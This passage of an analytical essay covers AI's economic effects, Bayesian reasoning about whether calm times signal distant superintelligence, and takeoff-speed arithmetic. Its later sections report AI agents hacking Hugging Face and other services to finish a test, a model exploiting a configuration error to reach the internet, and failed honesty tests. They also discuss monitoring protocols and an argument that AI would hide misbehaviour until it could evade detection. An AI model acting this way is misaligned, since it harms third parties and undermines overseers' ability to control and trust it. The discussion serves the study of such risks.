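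The company that He and colleagues studied shows how a firm can get past one of these bottlenecks. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity, measured in pull requests, within a year. Within ten months, the average developer had gone from 21 a month to 44. The company's total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, though this is a crude test of quality.

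AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had made the developers about 1.46 times as productive by this measure. That estimate is uncertain because the developers chose how much to use AI. The study also doesn't show what the extra code was worth to anyone.

Developers gained most from AI in newer projects, a parallel with the factories. Adopting AI raised their output of pull requests by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer projects also use more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

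The two studies differ on why the gains grow over time. He and colleagues found that developers' output rose with their accumulated use of AI. This suggests that people need time to learn, but the researchers could not separate the effect of learning from that of better models. Demirer and colleagues think better models explain most of the growth. If they are right, the delay could shrink as fast as the models improve, but it will shrink more slowly if people mainly need practice.

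Even the speed-up in programming has become hard to measure. When METR (2026) tried to update its experiment on programmers' speed, so many developers refused to work without AI that it considered the new data unreliable. METR thinks AI speeds developers up more now than in early 2025.

### Jobs that firms do not fill

Employers report few job losses so far. In Goldman's survey, 84% of owners who used AI had not changed their workforce because of it, 6% had cut staff and 5% had added staff. A US Chamber of Commerce report is more positive. In it, 47% of small businesses say AI is creating jobs and 6% say it lets them reduce headcount, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). The Chamber is a business lobby, so its description of AI as a "job growth engine" deserves some caution.

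AI's effect on jobs may fall mostly on people whom firms never hire. According to PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, small firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off. If a company of 100 people loses 15 a year and replaces only 12, nobody is laid off, but the company hires a fifth fewer people than if it had replaced everyone. Someone looking for a first job would find fewer openings, which people already at the company might not notice.

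If this is happening, young people's employment should fall first in the jobs that AI does well. But remote work could also cause such a fall. Many of these jobs, such as programming, are easy to do from home, and firms may hire fewer beginners because it is hard to train them remotely. Researchers can separate the two explanations by comparing jobs that are equally easy to do from home but differ in how much of the work AI can do.

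Executives and employees also expect AI to affect employment differently. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees predicted a rise of 0.5%. Both changes are far smaller than what Altman or Amodei expects.

### What the productivity figures show

American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but AI is probably not the main reason. Since late 2019, output per hour in businesses outside farming has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Over ten years, those rates add up to growth of 24% and 16%.

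AI does not explain the timing well. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, when ChatGPT was only weeks old and hardly any firm could have reorganised around it. Productivity growth then slowed while AI improved and more firms used it. Growth fell from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a Polish news report. It was 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

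Productivity growth looked much better in the third quarter alone, at an annual rate of 3.6%. But quarterly figures are volatile, as Mutikani points out in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* (2026), and statisticians often revise them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8% in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It later lowered the figure to 1.8%, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* (2026).

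The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year. The revision to that one quarter was twice as large as this yearly gain. Even if the executives are right, economists will need several years of data to see the effect.

Workers' share of economic output fell to 53% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. One would expect a decline if AI let companies produce more without hiring, but the share was already falling long before ChatGPT.

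### Why AI might not take decades

AI companies' revenue is the best evidence that AI is spreading faster than electricity did. OpenAI reached annualised revenue of about $20 billion three years after it released ChatGPT. Eighteen years after the first power stations opened, electric motors still drove less than a twentieth of factory machinery. One software company increased its spending on AI tools per developer twentyfold in nine months, which companies rarely do for tools they don't find useful.

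However, revenue measures what customers pay, and some may be paying in the hope of gains that have not come yet. Revenue is also small compared with the whole economy. Even if every OpenAI customer were American, five times the company's 2025 revenue would be only about a third of 1% of American output.

A more basic objection is that the comparison with electricity fails if AI can do whole jobs. Unlike a motor, a capable enough agent could redesign the work around itself, write the new software and train the staff. When He and colleagues' company ran short of reviewers, it did not need 20 years to solve the problem, because AI could do much of the reviewing too. A new company might avoid reorganisation by starting with many agents and few employees. Older firms would then have to change quickly or lose customers.

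These are good reasons to doubt that AI will take 40 years to have its main effects. But a new company still has to find customers, and the app stores show that cheap production doesn't guarantee them. People may also insist on an accountable human in medicine or law. The delay will probably be much shorter in software than in hospitals, and national statistics will average the two.

### Signs that the delay is ending

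The earliest signs of faster economic change should appear in software. If releases and app use began to grow as fast as pull requests, the later stages would no longer be holding programmers back. Companies could benefit without first replacing their old systems if developers began to gain as much in old code as in new.

In the wider economy, the share of executives who see no effect on productivity would have to fall well below nine in ten. Small firms would start paying for agents that handle core operations, instead of using free chatbots for odd jobs. Official productivity would have to grow unusually fast for several years, and fastest in the industries that use AI most. One good year would not be enough, since growth reached 3.2% in 2024, when very few firms used agents. If the J-curve applies to AI, official figures will overstate productivity growth in the first strong years, because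 they will include the return on earlier investment that nobody counted at the time.

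## Whether an uneventful present says anything about what comes next

If official statistics would show an AI boom only years after it began, ordinary growth figures can't settle whether superintelligence is close. Many people argue that life would already feel different if something so large were about to happen. Others think because AI has improved smoothly so far, people will be able to live with whatever comes next. Both arguments rely on Altman's remark that things are "much less weird" than they should be, which he made a year before the events of 2026.

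### What became public in 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July because they had identified it as a possible source of models and data for completing their test, ABC News reports. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that by October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic has also disclosed incidents of its own.

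OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on models it meant to release, according to its August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). At the time, its largest planned training run was still on hold. In September, another internal model used a configuration mistake to get limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and it now trains them without internet access. It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

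The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). As in the Census Bureau's survey, "super intelligence" here just means AI, so these agreements sound stranger than they are. No written statement from the talks mentions the military agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

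The official statements about cryptography on 2 December were more unusual. The NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, said jointly with two other agencies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies added that recent advances in AI do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies supported the government's call to move faster to newer encryption, and that the NSA did not say which systems the discoveries affect.

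Anthropic had published one finding two days earlier, but experts cited in MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* say it is theoretical and falls far short of breaking the standards it concerns. Experts also told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. Officials have confirmed that some systems have weaknesses, and they consider these weaknesses serious enough to hurry the upgrade.

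Little of this has changed how most people spend their day. Anthropic studied 2,000 Claude users and found that they were about as satisfied with their lives as the general public. thezvi reports that how much they used Claude had no discernible link with their wellbeing, although their sense of their own capabilities dipped slightly over six months. As Anthropic's own customers, they may not be typical. thezvi also notes that purchases made by AI agents rose 80-fold in three months, but from such a small base that they do not yet affect the economy. However, ABC News mentions thousands of job cuts that employers in technology, airlines and other industries attributed to AI.

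Altman's remark therefore still fairly describes most people's lives, but no longer the AI companies or the officials who deal with them. Patel had noticed the same contrast when he interviewed Sutskever in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Companies were investing about 1% of GDP in AI, yet Patel was struck by "how normal the slow takeoff feels".

### From calm to distance

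An observation is evidence for one possibility over another only if it is more likely under that possibility. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence is equally likely to be two or twenty years away. She guesses that everyday life would have an 80% chance of looking ordinary now if superintelligence were two years away, and a 95% chance if it were twenty. She then looks outside and sees an ordinary street.

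Bayes' rule gives her new odds. She multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what she saw if superintelligence is near divided by its probability if superintelligence is far away:

new odds = 1 × (0.80 / 0.95) = 0.84

Odds of 0.84 to 1 equal a probability of 0.84/1.84, or about 46%. Seeing an ordinary street has lowered her estimate by only four percentage points. If she had started at 30%, she would now be at about 27%.

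She can't repeat the calculation for every calm year as if each were new evidence. Five calm years would lower her estimate from 50% to about 30% only if the years were independent. If life stayed ordinary in 2025 because companies were slow to adopt AI, the same cause probably kept it ordinary in 2026.

People with very different views expect the same calm. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky wrote that he expects world output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that in Altman's version, the transformation begins while daily life still seems normal. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay on Normal Tech, argues that AGI would have no immediate impact on the world, so calm would be likely even if AGI already existed.

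The clearest exception is Christiano's 2018 view that incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world where, as Yudkowsky quotes him, "crazy stuff is already happening". If he was right, calm today is a good reason to think that such AI is not close.

A second invented example shows what calm can do when there are three possibilities. Each starts with a probability of one third.

| Possibility | Chance that life looks ordinary now | Probability after seeing ordinary life |
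|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is near, with large effects beforehand | 40% | 18% |
| Superintelligence is near, with few effects beforehand | 90% | 40% |
| Superintelligence is far away | 95% | 42% |

The combined probability of the two "near" cases falls from 67% to 58%, but the one with few early effects is now more than twice as likely as the one with many. On these numbers, an uneventful present is better evidence that any warning will be short than that superintelligence is far away.

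An uneventful present would be stronger evidence that superintelligence is far off if little were changing even in the places where change should appear first. METR found acceleration inside Anthropic. Suppose it had found none, and that such a result had a 15% chance if superintelligence were near and a 75% chance if it were far. A 50% probability that superintelligence is near would then have fallen to about 17%. It would also help if people who expect superintelligence soon decided in advance what results would count for or against their view, as sceptics should.

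The unusual events of 2026 are also evidence. Suppose our observer thinks a year of escaped agents and halted training had a 60% chance of happening if superintelligence were near and a 20% chance if it were far. Her odds then triple. Combined with the ordinary street, this would raise her estimate from 50% to about 72%, provided the two kinds of evidence don't overlap. Someone who agrees with LeCun that bad test environments explain the break-in would consider it nearly as likely either way, and would barely change her estimate. The two would disagree about what caused the events, which investigators can study but the ordinary street does little to clarify.

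### From smooth to gentle

It is reasonable to expect AI to keep improving without a huge leap. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a leap by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier pace. If a score normally rises by ten points a year and a single advance adds 100, that advance is a ten-year discontinuity. AI Impacts considers such leaps extremely rare in technology and found no convincing argument that AGI will be an exception, though it regards the question as open.

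Smooth progress can still be fast. In 2018 Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. Similarly, it would double over eight years before it first doubled over two. Kokotajlo checked whether the past fits this pattern and found only two apparent exceptions, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture. A slow takeoff in this sense would therefore be historically normal.

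Two hypothetical economies both start at size 1. The first doubles every four years. The second doubles in four years, then two, then one, then half a year, and so on, following the curve *f*(*t*) = 8/(8 − *t*), where *t* is the number of years since the start.

| Year | Doubles every 4 years | Doubles in 4, 2, 1, ½ … years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 8 |
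| 7.5 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 7.9 | 3.9 | 80 |

Both curves are smooth, with no jump or corner before year 8. After four years the economies are the same size. But the accelerating economy's doublings take 4, 2, 1, ½, … years, which add up to 8, so an endless series of doublings fits into eight years. Like the earlier series of ever-shorter AI generations, this one could never finish in practice, but it could run long enough to transform the world.

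The accelerating economy even counts as a slow takeoff under Christiano's definition, because its four-year doubling ends at year 4 and its first one-year doubling doesn't begin until year 6. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen says he thinks "fast" and "slow" takeoff are unclear concepts that people should rely on less. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls curves of this kind "continuous, but fast". World output over the past 10,000 years roughly follows such a curve, and on that scale the industrial revolution looks like a sudden jump.

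Under Christiano's definition, an uneventful present does count as evidence against believing both that superintelligence is close and that takeoff will be slow. Suppose superintelligence arrived at the end of 2028 and doubled world output during 2029. A slow takeoff would require output to have already doubled between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. If it grew by 3% in each of the first two years, it would then have to grow by 37% in both 2027 and 2028. Anyone who expects output to double in 2029 should therefore expect a fast takeoff by this definition, unless they think even a superintelligence would need years to double the economy.

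AI can also improve steadily and still affect total output suddenly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into what AI produces and what everything else produces, and argues that AI's part may stay too small to notice until just before it becomes transformative. A reply in the same discussion, apparently by Christiano, works through the simplest case, in which human output stays at 1, AI can replace people perfectly, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was only 1/81, or about 1.2% of human output, so the total was 1.012. The total almost doubled over those four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling and make this a slow takeoff.

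If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, total output would first double within a year when AI output went from 0.125 to 1.25. The total would rise from 1.125 to 2.25 that year, after growing by only about 12% over the previous four. AI output would grow at a constant percentage rate in both cases, but in the faster one, people would see almost the whole effect in a single year.

The reply puts the chance of a fast takeoff by the 2018 definition at 40–50%, up from 30%, mostly in scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow. According to the reply, a real takeoff might be slower than this arithmetic implies, mainly because people and AI can produce more together than apart and because chips and other capital take time to build. But it could also be faster if companies put a large share of their AI systems to work on AI research. The reply describes a slow takeoff as very likely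 if AI revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars before AI becomes transformative. OpenAI's revenue is still far below that.

A smooth change can also have an abrupt effect if it crosses a threshold. Yudkowsky's example in the debate is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite. Suppose each split atom causes an average of *k* more to split. When *k* is below 1, a single split atom leads to 1/(1 − *k*) in total, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. Once *k* is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. The builders raised *k* gradually, and an hour before the pile became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining. AI can keep speeding up its own development if *λ* exceeds *β*, which is also a threshold that AI could cross through a small improvement.

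Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separates the idea that AGI will emerge suddenly from the idea that explosive change will follow it. Someone can reject the first and still expect the second. If AI progress is smooth, people who measure the right thing often enough should be able to predict roughly what the next model will do. But smooth progress doesn't guarantee them time to prepare or a result they will like. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists several ways AI could lead to disaster, including deliberate misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power in a few hands, none of which requires a sudden jump in ability.

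### Whether people will respond to warnings

Smooth progress is much safer if people react to small accidents before large ones happen. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* makes a version of this argument, describing the *AI 2027* scenario as possible but less likely than before and predicting warning signs if the world is on that path. In a reply on LessWrong, a writer who admits to bias says the story of *AI 2027* seems to be "basically what's actually going to happen" (*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*).

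Institutions have responded to technical warnings before. In the 1990s, programmers realised that many computers would misread the year 2000, and governments and companies repaired most important systems in time. But everyone knew the deadline, and the fault could not change in ways that made it harder to fix.

Events in 2026 give some support to people who expect a gentle transition. Before the July break-in, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which a model could use tools. Its new system covers all such training of its more capable models. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which is a real burden for a company short of chips.

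In response, Trump signed an order in June asking companies to let the government evaluate models before a wider release, and Anthropic delayed its next model. Both companies now argue for some form of limit on AI development. Most people in 2025 would not have predicted such large concessions from two competitors.

OpenAI's new precautions did not stop another model from reaching the internet in September, weeks after the company announced them. Outside evaluators then found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, NDTV reports. The pause was brief, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after it scrapped version 6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reports, while Yassamin Ansari,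 a Democratic member of Congress, wants an urgent pause. Warnings have changed what companies do, but they have not yet produced rules that would force an unwilling company to stop.

How much time a warning leaves also matters. Suppose people get a clear warning when AI has a quarter of the ability that would make it uncontrollable, so two doublings remain. If ability doubles every four years, they have eight years to respond. On the accelerating curve, they have three years if the next two doublings take two years and one year, but only nine months if they take six months and three months. The same warning is therefore less useful the later it comes on that curve.

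Cryptography shows how long a response can take even when nobody disputes the need for it. Officials in the United States, Britain and elsewhere want large organisations to finish moving to newer encryption by the start of 2031, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. That deadline is four years away, so the move would fit comfortably into eight years but not into three.

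Yudkowsky doubts that people would use the time well anyway. In 2021 he pointed out that Covid-19 had alarmed the whole world, yet governments had not scrambled to build more vaccine factories. The example only partly supports him, because countries did change daily life enormously within weeks in 2020. It suggests that public alarm can produce a large response that still leaves out some of the most useful measures.

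He also argues that warnings could stop when people need them most. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing would probably still get caught, so it has a reason to behave well until it can hide everything. The July break-in suggests that not all dangerous systems will wait that long, since OpenAI's agents misbehaved and were caught. But if later models learn to avoid detection, a year without incidents could mean either that the safeguards work or that the models have become better at evading them. Anthropic's new Siren test, which tempts agents to escape from 26 isolated environments, could help show which is true, as long as the agents don't realise that it is a test.
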